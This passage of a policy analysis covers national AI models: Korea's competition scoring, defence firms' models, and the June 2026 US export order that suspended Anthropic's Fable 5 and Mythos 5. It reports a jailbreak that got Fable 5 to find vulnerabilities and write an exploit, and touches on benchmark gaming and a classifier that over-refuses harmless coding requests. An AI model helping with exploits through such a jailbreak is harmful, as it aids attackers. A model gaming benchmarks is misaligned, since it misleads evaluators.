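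The decision did little to protect Korea from a cutoff, because Naver already had the weights and nobody abroad could take them back. A hidden backdoor in a foreign component is a more serious worry, but the ministry did not give that as its reason. It said that teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". This argument about learning makes sense if the aim is a Korean industry that can train any part of a model. It also serves a government that wants to call the result entirely Korean.

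The ministry then opened a new call for a fourth team, and in February it chose Motif, which had applied unsuccessfully the first time. DigitalToday reported that Motif would work from February to July, while the others worked from January to June. Critics complained that the government was changing its rules halfway through.

### The August 2026 result

The four teams submitted new models for the second round. Lee gives the ministry's scores, though the ministry published only averages and gaps:

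| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

A different team came first in each part. Motif came last overall, although its model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index and first among models from outside the United States and China. It scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif had about 30 employees.

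The way the ministry converted the scores explains some of this. The Artificial Analysis index counted for 25 points, and tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, counted for the other 15 benchmark points. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). A proportional conversion would have this effect, because 16 percent of 25 is 4. If the ministry used one, Motif earned 11.75 points on the index and LG 7.75. The four teams would have averaged 9.4 on this part, so they must have averaged about 13 out of 15 on the NIA's tests to reach the published average of 22.5. Those tests were apparently so easy for all four models that they hardly separated them.

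The ministry could instead have given full marks to a model that matched the world's best, which scored 63. Motif would then have led LG by 25 × 16/63, or 6.3 points, and SK Telecom by 4.8 points instead of 3. It is impossible to work out from the published figures whether this would have saved Motif. But the competition aimed for 95 percent of the leaders' performance, so one might have expected it to score models against the leaders. On this index, Motif had reached about 75 percent of the top score and LG 49 percent.

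Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister, gave a different explanation in Kim Hyun-ah (2026), *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination*. He said that the Artificial Analysis score was worth only 25 points, and that Motif did worse on usability and applicability, which were worth 75. That overstates the weight of usability, because the 75 points also include the NIA's benchmarks and the experts' other criteria. The ministry later said that usability was worth 15 of the experts' 35 points, up from 10 in the first round. With the 25 points from users, usability was worth 40 points in total.

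Some Koreans had suspected Motif of "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to do well on a particular test. Ryu said that this had no effect on the result, and that Artificial Analysis had looked for systematic memorisation and found no evidence of it. About 1,400 members of the public applied to be judges, the ministry drew 200 at random, and 185 took part. Ahn (2026) reports in the Korean-language *GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams* that their votes were worth 10 points and did not change who went through.

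LG had earned 33.6 of the 40 benchmark points in January, according to Seo (2026) in *Upset in the Global Benchmark Evaluation*. It was now last of the four on the Artificial Analysis index, even though its new K-EXAONE was more than three times as large as the old one. In The Asia Business Daily's *LG 'K-EXAONE' Passes Second Indigenous AI Foundation Model Assessment*, LG says it spent the round learning to train and run very large models and expects better scores later.

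The tests had also changed. In January, part of the benchmark score came from tests the teams had proposed themselves. The ministry announced that some models, including LG's, had reached 100 percent or more of their targets, but each company had chosen its own target model. Companies had no such choice on the Artificial Analysis index, so LG's fall is probably in part a correction of the January score.

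### What the scoring rewards

The result is hard to reconcile with prestige as the main motive, because a government that mainly wanted to climb the world rankings would have kept Motif. Prestige matters more in how officials talk about the programme. Ryu pointed out that seven of the 58 companies on the Artificial Analysis index are Korean, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, still cites Korea's rank of third in the world for notable AI models.

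Autonomy is mostly an entry requirement. A team must train its own weights, but the published scoring gives it little reason to reduce other kinds of dependence. The state pays for about 1,000 Nvidia chips for each team in the second half of 2026, which cost about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team to rent for six months. The clearest sign that the ministry also cares about hardware is its praise for Upstage's work with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip company.

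There is even less sign of narrative control. Nothing the ministry has described rewards a particular answer on politics or history, although the NIA's "social safety" category might cover some of this.

The scoring fits industrial policy best, which is close to the procurement motive. At least 40 points depended on whether people could use the model, and the ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for putting its model into Daum, a Korean web portal. Criteria like these favour companies that already have customers, such as a telecom operator that can show millions of people using its AI, over a laboratory with 30 staff. Motif asked the ministry whether the users knew whose model they were testing. If they did, the well-known companies would have had a further advantage.

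Outside experts disagreed about what the next round should reward. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, quoted in Seo (2026), *How to Run the Third Evaluation*, would use foreign indices only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score. He warned that if they counted for more, Korea's budget would go into climbing a foreign leaderboard. The 25 points in August were within his limit. He also wanted usability judged by things anyone can check, such as response times and running costs, instead of by "a vote on impressions". Choi Byung-ho of Korea University thought that a sovereign model should suit Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs, which global benchmarks do not measure.

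The national model project matters little if nobody uses the winning model. Bae, the minister in charge, has admitted that many Korean workplaces still run Chinese open-weight models. In Seo (2026), *Deputy Prime Minister Bae: The National Model Project Continues*, he says the next goal should no longer be a few more points on a benchmark, but a model that people in the field choose. Users of the Chinese models already have protection from a sudden cutoff, so a Korean model has to offer something more.

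The companies would like the government to be their first customer. After parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into AI* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reported calls from industry and universities for the state to create early demand for domestic AI. The case for procurement as the main motive becomes much stronger if ministries respond by buying Korean models they would not otherwise choose, and weaker if they buy only where the Korean model is better.

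### A second Korean project

By September the government had begun to doubt the competition. Bae said that a system designed a year and a half earlier might no longer suit a technology that changes every three to six months. Ahn reports that Ryu thought 1,000 chips per company could not keep Korea close to the frontier, and that the companies and experts he consulted wanted the money concentrated on fewer developers. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker quoted in Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, wrote that American and Chinese AI had been advancing in 2025 too, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

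The government will run two projects. It will continue the competition and choose two final teams after an evaluation in February 2027. It will also give the developer of the new frontier project at least 10,000 chips, ten times what each team in the competition gets. Bae told parliament that he had first planned to give this project to the two finalists. He changed his mind because giving them so many chips would have looked like favouritism, as Seo (2026) reports in *Bae: Frontier AI Was Not the President's Order*. The government will hold a separate call for the project and take a stake in it, instead of giving the grant it had earlier planned.

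Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the total at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He feared that a company of that size would give whoever controlled it a monopoly, and that the government would pressure businesses to invest. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Government to Open Call for 4.7-Trillion-Won "Frontier AI" Project*, reports that the ministry wants to choose the recipient at about the same time as the competition's finalists.

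According to Bae, the two projects have different purposes. The competition is meant to produce models for industry that are cheap, fast and secure enough for particular jobs. The frontier project is meant to produce a "national strategic asset", and Bae defends it by warning that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could grow much wider. The desire for autonomy explains the frontier project better than it explains the competition, though buying so many foreign chips limits how much autonomy the project can deliver.

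### The Emirates, Kazakhstan, India and Switzerland

The United Arab Emirates has built a flagship model on a foreign one. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Abu Dhabi company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. It would not have qualified under Korea's rules. Chavez notes that it came out only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American companies. The Emirates was committing itself to American hardware through that project.

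K2 Think gives its owners some autonomy, although Alibaba can decline to publish the next Qwen base model. Prestige explains the project at least as well, because adapting a strong open model is the fastest way for a small country to get a respectable one. Procurement is an unlikely motive, because releasing a model openly is a poor way to capture buyers. Narrative control is also an unlikely reason for choosing Qwen as the base, since any political slant in it would be a Chinese one. Fine-tuning could still have changed the model's answers, and comparing them with Qwen's would show whether it did.

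Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, fits the autonomy motive worst. According to CNAS, the Chinese developer 01.AI gave direct technical support, and the model is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese model. If so, the supplier's contract would determine what Kazakhstan may inspect or change, and Kazakhstan would probably depend on the supplier for the next version. A government that feared only American companies might accept this. A simpler explanation would be that the government wanted a model that handles Kazakh better, or a national model to announce. CNAS does not describe any political filtering, which would suggest narrative control, or any rule requiring ministries to use the model, which would suggest procurement.

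India has the strongest claim to autonomy of the four, because it is working on every layer. It has operating programmes for computing, models and data, a combination that CNAS finds in only a handful of places, including South Korea, Britain and Taiwan. In the first half of 2026 it added four infrastructure projects, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. It also presented two models, Sarvam and Param2, at its AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February. A country seeking prestige would do this, but a summit is a convenient place to launch a model whatever the reason for building it. Later developments would be better evidence of India's motive, such as whether its ministries adopt the models and whether they are free to choose alternatives.

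The canton of Ticino uses Switzerland's Apertus model for confidential translations. This supports a modest form of the autonomy motive, in which control of data matters more than the risk of being cut off from foreign models. It counts against prestige as a motive, because the job is small and attracts little attention, and translation gives a government little chance to steer political opinion. It also does not look like protection for a national champion, because the fine-tuned Apertus did the job better than Meta's Llama Scout.

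The Ticino case is weaker evidence for training a model from scratch. The canton fine-tuned Apertus for the task, but CNAS does not report whether anyone did the same with Llama Scout. If nobody did, the result may show only that fine-tuning helps. Llama Scout also has open weights, so the canton could have run it on its own machines and kept the documents just as private.

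## Defence firms and military customers

Armed forces may be the easiest public customers for a Korean model to win, since SK Telecom has already worked with the defence ministry on military versions of A.X K1. But a phone company that sells to soldiers is very different from an arms maker that trains a model, and a claim that governments often build domestic models "through defence firms" could refer to either. There are at least four arrangements:

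- A defence firm trains the model, and normally owns the weights.
- A defence firm joins a consortium and advises on a model that another company trains.
- A civilian developer sells its model, or a version of it, to the armed forces.
- A defence firm integrates other companies' models into military software and trains none itself.

A defence firm builds a model, in the ordinary sense, only if it trains the model itself. This also matters for safety, because whoever holds the weights decides what the model learns to refuse, who may test it and whether anyone else sees the results. A firm that integrates another developer's model can pick a safer one, but it has little say in how the developer trained it.

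### Turkish defence firms with their own models

Havelsan, a Turkish defence software company, comes closest to the plain meaning of the claim. OYAK (2025), the business group of the Turkish military's pension fund, lists it as a subsidiary of the Turkish Armed Forces Foundation. In February 2024 Havelsan presented MAIN, an AI platform for Turkish institutions. A director, Arif Furkan Mendi, said that the company had "compiled open-source data to create our own model" and depended on no outside software (TRT World, 2024). That could mean that Havelsan trained a model from scratch, or that it further trained somebody else's open model on data it had collected, as most civilian developers of domestic models do.

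Marketing Türkiye reports that public and military bodies get priority access to MAIN and that the general public cannot use it. The model can run on an institution's closed network, and Havelsan kept it small, at nine billion parameters, to limit the hardware it needs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on one good graphics card, so MAIN is much easier to install on a warship than a model like A.X K2. With 688 billion parameters, A.X K2 would need nearly 1,400 gigabytes, or ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, just to hold the weights.

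Naval Technology reports that Havelsan is integrating its language model, MAIN, into ADVENT, its combat management system for warships. ADVENT brings a ship's sensors and weapons together on the operators' screens. It is in service in nine countries including Türkiye, according to Joint Forces News, which describes MAIN's role in it as helping with maintenance and decisions. If Havelsan sells the combined system abroad, a model first built to protect Turkish data will become part of an arms export, and the foreign navies that buy it will depend on Türkiye. Havelsan has since shown a further AI layer for operators, ADVENT-AI (Naval News, *HAVELSAN Unveils ADVENT-AI Combat Management System at SAHA 2026*, 2026), which may or may not use MAIN.

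The drone maker Baykar is a stranger case, because it helped to build an open-source chatbot for the public. It developed the model, T3 AI, with the Turkish Technology Team Foundation. Beta testing began in July 2025 on a social network that Baykar also helped to develop, where users talk to the model by tagging it in posts. The network's promoters call it a "safe and national alternative" to foreign ones, according to Turkish Minute. T3 AI's partners include the education ministry, the state news agency, the public broadcaster and Microsoft, as Daily Sabah's *In AI, Türkiye wants to replicate gains achieved in defense industry* reports. These partners would suit a project to shape public narrative better than a military one, though the list does not show what answers the model gives.

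Building a domestic model also brings some prestige. Daily Sabah's *Beta version of 1st Turkish large language model T3AI launched* (2025) described T3 AI as the first Turkish large language model, although Havelsan had presented MAIN 17 months earlier.

Türkiye may be unusual in relying on defence firms this much. Its drones have made the arms industry a national success story, and Daily Sabah reports that the government hopes to repeat that success in AI, including through exports. This motive is closer to industrial policy than to fear of being cut off from foreign AI. Even there, the state's civilian research council, TÜBİTAK, is building another language model.

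### Britain's Lumen Sovereign consortium

British defence firms have so far played a smaller part. In June 2026 the London startup Cosine announced a coalition to design Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) names 13 institutions. Four are defence contractors (BAE Systems, Babcock, Leonardo and Thales UK), and most of the others are telecoms companies, banks and other financial firms. Vodafone joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*.

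The members signed memoranda of understanding that commit them to help define the model's uses, security rules and governance, but these are not orders. In the comments Cosine published, some members were more enthusiastic than others. Babcock's head of AI said the company was looking for sovereign AI tools and wanted to design models with Cosine for "very complex defence environments". BAE's technology director committed the company to very little, calling the project "an encouraging example of innovation in practice".

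Cosine trains the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. It plans to "upcycle" an existing mixture-of-experts design, which typically means copying parts of a trained model to make more experts, then continuing training so that the copies learn different things. Cosine also refers to "continual pre-training", so it is probably starting from somebody else's weights, but it does not name the model. The rules of Korea's competition would have required Cosine to reset those weights.

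The budget is 500,000 hours of Nvidia GH200 chips, against roughly 860,000 chip-hours for A.X K2. A GH200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers usually get something like 40 percent of that in practice, so Cosine's budget comes to

500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

This is about a fourteenth of the European Union's threshold. The finished model's total would be higher because it would include the base model's original training, but 7 × 10²³ is below frontier scale. Cosine will use a third of that computing for software engineering and the rest for work such as cybersecurity testing, money-laundering alerts and clinical trials. Lumen Sovereign may be a useful coding model that some defence firms use, but it does not look like a military model.

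Cosine says customers will be able to run Lumen Sovereign entirely on their own machines. That gives them control of a copy, but the announcement doesn't specify who will own the weights or whether customers may retrain them. Babcock would presumably want the right to retrain them if it is serious about making its own versions.

### Korean civilian developers looking for military work

In Korea, civilian companies are approaching the military. Naver Cloud and NC AI, an offshoot of the games company NCSoft, lost their places in the national model competition in January. Lee (2026) reports in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* that both were pursuing defence work by June.

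NC AI has the firmer commitment. The Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons research body, chose it and Hyundai Rotem, which makes tanks and trains, for a project on robots for future battlefields. NC AI, the civilian developer of the two, will build the "world model", which predicts how a physical scene will change, so that unmanned vehicles can practise in simulation before deployment. This is a very different product from the chatbots in the national competition. NC AI says an earlier world model of its own came close to Nvidia's Cosmos on 18 tasks with about a quarter of the processors that the top models use.

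Naver was trying to sell AI to the military but had announced no contract. It had set up a defence task force under its chief executive and, at a seminar in Daejeon, proposed a complete system: its HyperCLOVA X models, its own cloud, and small data centres for frontline bases, ships and mobile command posts. Naver would also send engineers to work alongside the troops, an approach the American company Palantir popularised. One of the models, HyperCLOVA X OMNI, would combine different kinds of battlefield data into a single picture for commanders.

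Naver lost its place in the competition because it used borrowed Chinese encoders. A defence ministry has more reason than a science ministry to care about such encoders, because a hidden backdoor in one could affect what a commander sees. Lee does not report which encoders Naver would use for military customers.

The timing suggests that companies may go into defence because they need customers, not only because armies ask for a domestic model. Naver had lost the state-funded chips that came with the competition and had to find other public-sector business. Lee gives no contract values for either company, so it is hard to judge how much this business is worth.

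### Integrators in Britain and the Emirates

The most precise contract figure in Britain is for Arondite, a London defence company that will not build a foundation model. In December 2026 the government gave it £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models in and out without replacing the underlying systems. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) says the models can come from many suppliers. Arondite will extend Cobalt, its software for coordinating sensors, drones and units, which British commandos and an airborne brigade already use.

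The money comes from a £180 million programme that makes the state an early customer for British startups. Companies keep the intellectual property they create, so Arondite will own the connecting software, while each model's developer keeps the weights. If a supplier withdraws, the army can switch to another, which gives it a modest and fairly cheap kind of autonomy. The contract costs about $4 million, roughly a seventh of what Korea pays to rent chips for one team for six months.

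The ministry seems to have wanted an integrator from the start. *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, a government call for bids, asks firms to connect data and frontier AI securely across defence systems, but does not ask them to train a model. The French defence group Thales argues for the same priority in *The harness, not the model*, and says in a white paper (Thales, 2026) that defence needs many coordinated suppliers instead of a single central AI programme. Thales sells integration, so it has a commercial interest in this position. Its British arm has also signed up to help shape Lumen Sovereign, which is compatible with this position because a company that can swap models would like a British one to be available.

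In the Emirates, defenseAI launched publicly in November 2026 after three years of working in secret. It has more than 100 engineers and sells four battle-management products, covering command, battlefield awareness, planning and readiness. Technical Review Middle East's *UAE sovereign military AI expands as defenseAI launches C5I suite* describes the software as proprietary and designed in the country. That makes the software domestic, but battle-management software can use a language model from anywhere, or none. The company is probably an integrator, though that judgment relies on its marketing.

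In another Emirati case, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, best known for its open Falcon models, has spun out three defence AI startups, which exhibited at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June, according to TradeArabia's *Three Abu Dhabi defence AI startups debut at Eurosatory Paris* (2026). It is unclear whether their products use Falcon. If they do, a civilian model has entered the arms trade through its own developer; otherwise, the startups' only connection to Falcon is that the institute created both.

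### Why armed forces want the weights on their own machines

Armed forces have four practical reasons to want local weights, and they apply whoever trained the model.

The simplest reason for a military to want a domestic model is to protect classified data. A soldier who pastes an intelligence report into an outside supplier's chatbot sends it to that supplier's servers. Mendi said at the launch of MAIN, Havelsan's assistant, that it would prevent such leaks.

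Many military networks also have no connection to the internet. To use a model on one of these "air-gapped" networks, staff copy the weights onto machines inside it and bring in later versions on physical media after security checks. Questions and answers then stay inside the network, so the developer cannot monitor them for misuse. It also cannot fix a newly discovered jailbreak until the customer installs an update.

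War can cut connections that work in peacetime, so Naver wants data centres on ships and in mobile command posts. For the same reason, defenseAI advertises software for operations that cannot depend on one network or location, according to The National's *UAE's defenseAI pledges 'unified operational picture' on the battlefield* (2026). A supplier's government might also oppose the war. Türkiye has some experience of depending on a foreign supplier. In 2019 the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme after it bought Russian air-defence missiles.

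The remaining reason is the supplier's own rules. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a step meant to keep it out of military contractors' work. Anthropic went to court.

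Other countries' defence ministries could draw two lessons from this. First, the Pentagon, the world's richest military customer, could not get the terms it wanted by negotiating, and a ministry in Seoul or Ankara has far less to bargain with. Second, the Pentagon's retaliation can affect foreign companies. BAE Systems does a lot of business with the Pentagon, so a label like this could restrict which models it uses for that work, even if the British government has no objection to them.

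The dispute shows that armed forces have a reason to want models free of a supplier's rules, but it does not show that anyone built one for that reason. Havelsan presented MAIN two years before the dispute. Cosine announced its coalition four months after it, but the company's case for Lumen Sovereign rests on dependence, data control, security and price, and does not mention usage rules. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* connects the model to the June cutoff instead. Some people who urge governments to control their own AI also have something to sell. *'You want to control your own AI'* (Collins, 2026) reports such advice from the founder of the company behind the Pegasus spyware.

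For armed forces that want to set their own limits on how they use a model, holding the weights locally probably matters more than having a domestic developer. If they run an open-weight model on a closed network, the developer cannot switch it off, even if the licence forbids military use. A domestic developer may still object to some military uses, as Anthropic does in the United States, although its government has more ways to overrule it than to overrule a foreign supplier.

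Open weights on domestic machines meet the other three needs as well. On the same day as Arondite's award, the British government gave the startup Doubleword £2 million to provide leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. That contract is for government in general, but an army could use the same method. The remaining military arguments for training at home are hidden backdoors and a possible shortage of new open models, and these are much narrower than the general case for keeping data inside the country.

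### What a defence buyer does to disclosure

The government gave an exact price for only one of Arondite's two recent British contracts, the one from the Cabinet Office's startup programme. Three weeks before that price was published, the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026) had announced the other, a Royal Navy deal for Cobalt, and described its value only as "multi-million". Nexithon Technologies' *Britain Bought the Glue* (2026) puts the Navy deal at roughly £6 million, a figure it traces to Arondite through a trade publication. Nexithon's piece is investor commentary, and it gives Arondite's headcount as 150, which is the target for 2027; the current figure is 80. The price is plausible, but it is public because Arondite disclosed it, not the government.

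Price matters less for safety than whether outsiders can check how a military model behaves. SK Telecom has published the weights of its civilian models, a technical report on A.X K2 and its own jailbreak results, so outsiders can check at least some of its claims. Those results do not necessarily apply to a military version. Further training can change what a model refuses, and an army may well want fewer refusals, since a model that will not discuss explosives is less useful to military engineers. Outsiders cannot run jailbreak tests on MAIN because the model is closed to the public.

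T3 AI also comes partly from a weapons company, but it is open source and anyone on the social network can ask it questions. The comparison suggests that secrecy depends more on who will use a model than on who built it, though two models are weak evidence.

The purchasing process can become less visible too. A new British taskforce for AI on the front line is exempt from the usual financial and procedural controls, according to the government announcement *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The exemptions are meant to save time, which is reasonable when the technology changes every few months, but they also remove some of the paperwork that auditors and journalists normally use to learn what the ministry has bought.

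Some secrecy is sensible, because an army that published the prompts that defeat its planning assistant would help its enemies. But somebody independent of the supplier still has to test for such prompts. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the trade body techUK, argues that sovereignty depends on being able to verify independently what a system does, as well as on where companies build and host it. By that standard, a ministry that buys a British model and takes the developer's word for its behaviour has gained less control than it thinks. Civilian regulators may not check the model either, because AI laws often exempt military systems.

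### How often defence firms build the model

The Turkish, British, Korean and Emirati cases divide fairly evenly:

| Case | Arrangement | Public sign of military demand |
|---|---|---|
| MAIN | Defence firm trains the model | Integration into a naval combat system |
| T3 AI | Defence firm trains it with a foundation | None; it serves a social network |
| Lumen Sovereign | Defence firms join a consortium | Memoranda from four contractors |
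| A.X K1 versions | Civilian developer supplies the military | Work with the defence ministry for four services |
| NC AI's world model | Civilian developer, with a tank maker | State weapons research project |
| Naver Cloud | Civilian developer offers its models | Task force and sales plan |
| Arondite's Cobalt | Defence firm integrates | £3.1 million contract and a Royal Navy deal |
| defenseAI | Defence firm, probably an integrator | Systems in the field, by its own account |

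Defence firms helped to train two of the eight models, both in Türkiye, and only MAIN has an obvious military use. Eight cases from four countries are not a representative sample, but they give little support to the idea that domestic models usually come from the arms industry. CNAS's index lists about 63 model projects, so firms like Havelsan would need to have helped train many more of them to justify saying that defence firms often do this. The claim that defence firms are often involved as advisers, partners or integrators is easier to defend.

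Britain is also putting money into military AI. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a framework worth up to £900 million under which 26 suppliers provide AI to help the army make decisions. Thales expects annual British defence spending on AI and autonomy to rise from £380 million to £1.3 billion by the end of the decade. These figures cover far more than language models. Most of the money could go on drones, sensors and software, and none might reach anyone who trains a foundation model. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) announced in November that the state had also invested in Agon, a British company that makes autonomous defence systems, but this does not show that Agon trains its own foundation model.

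Secrecy makes all these counts too low, though very large models are harder to hide than small ones because training them takes many chips for a long time. Training a nine-billion-parameter model, the size of MAIN, on a trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²² operations, which 256 chips of the kind Cosine is using could finish in about six days. Any middle power with a modest military data centre could do that without announcing it.

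Downloading an open-weight model and installing it on a closed network would be easier still, and can be done without signing a contract with the developer or even contacting it. The announced cases probably lean towards companies that want publicity, such as startups looking for investors and arms makers looking for export orders. defenseAI had systems in the field before it announced its existence, so a count made in October 2026 would have missed it. The most common military arrangement may well be a foreign open model that an army runs on its own machines without disclosing it, with no domestic developer involved.

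## The June 2026 loss of access to Anthropic's models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two strongest models. An army running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected. The loss of access is the nearest thing to a real-world test of the autonomy motive. If governments build domestic models because they fear a cutoff, this one should have led some of them to spend money they would not have spent otherwise.

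### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to everyone, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a scheme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's best model to find software flaws before attackers do. About 200 firms had access to Mythos this way in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency took part from Korea (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *Anthropic Pulled the Trigger*, in Korean).

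The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. It was an "is-informed letter", which privately notifies a company of an extra licence requirement. Mayer Brown's legal briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. A briefing from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

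Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve letters of this kind (S&P Global, 2026). An allied government may find this the most worrying detail, because one department can cut off its access without consulting the diplomats responsible for the alliance.

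### The reason for the order

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the dispute ended, reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one.

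Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If these tests are right, attackers could get whatever help the order denied them from other models, including one made by a Chinese company that the Commerce Department does not control.

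The administration disagrees with Anthropic about how serious the flaw was. Its officials say Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the dispute and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look small.

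### How access returned

Access returned in two steps, starting with American organisations. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But when Anthropic announced the change, it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, and was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's other members, including the foreign ones.

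Anthropic made concessions too. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also increases refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models for testing, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

These promises give other governments nothing directly. British users lost access to Fable 5 even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before the launch. Lifting the controls also does not rule out another cutoff. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's preferred process. Moving to another American supplier would not remove the risk, because OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small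 set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### What a domestic model could have replaced

For most customers the damage was limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too little time for a hospital or tax office to become dependent on it. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, both probably better than anything a middle power had built from scratch. A national model like the one Korea was paying for would have gone unused, even in the kind of emergency used to justify building one as a fallback.

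Only the foreign members of Glasswing lost something they could not easily replace. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only another frontier model could have done the same work. The episode is therefore weak evidence for building a modest domestic model, and better evidence for building a frontier model or securing a firmer agreement with the supplier.

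A government could still reasonably plan for something worse. The next order might cover older models as well, or last longer than 18 days.

### South Korea's cybersecurity model

Five government programmes could show an effect of the cutoff, but two of them were public before it happened:

| Programme | When it became public | Money or contract |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's national model competition | June 2025 | State-funded chips for each team |
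| EU technological sovereignty package | 3 June 2026 | €422 billion target, financing unsettled |
| Korea's cybersecurity model | July 2026 | Up to 256 chips for ten months |
| Korea's frontier project | July 2026, as a request for funds | 4.7 trillion won |
| Britain's purchase of open-weight hosting | December 2026 | £2 million |

The Korean cybersecurity model has the clearest link to the loss of access. Anthropic had revealed an earlier version of Mythos in April, and Seoul first responded by trying to get access. Kim Ji-sun's Korean-language column of 4 June, *Expectations for 'K-Security'* (2026), describes the government and industry exploring partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The science ministry's May plan against AI-driven attacks included a system for sharing newly found vulnerabilities quickly. Lee Na-yeon reports that the government began officially stressing the need for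 its own security model only after the cutoff.

On 16 July Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told President Lee Jae Myung that Korea would have a cybersecurity model by the end of the year, made by training its existing national models on security data. The president said Korea should assume access would be blocked, and prepare. The ministry invited bids in August, and on 3 September it chose a consortium of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom. The ministry had disqualified Naver Cloud from the national competition in January.

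The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the state will lend the consortium up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months, and that the ministry planned to sign the contract in September. After five months it will review progress and decide whether to continue. If the chips rent for about the same price it pays in the national competition, all 256 would cost about 17 billion won ($13 million) for the ten months.

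Naver is putting in far more. Jang (2026), in the Korean-language *Naver Wins the 'Security AI' Project*, reports that it committed 4,000 B200s of its own to pre-training and started before the ministry had picked a winner. A later interview, Jang's *Naver Puts In 200 Billion Won*, values those chips at about 200 billion won. A B200 can do about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 percent efficiency the 4,000 chips would do

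4,000 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 2.2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations a day.

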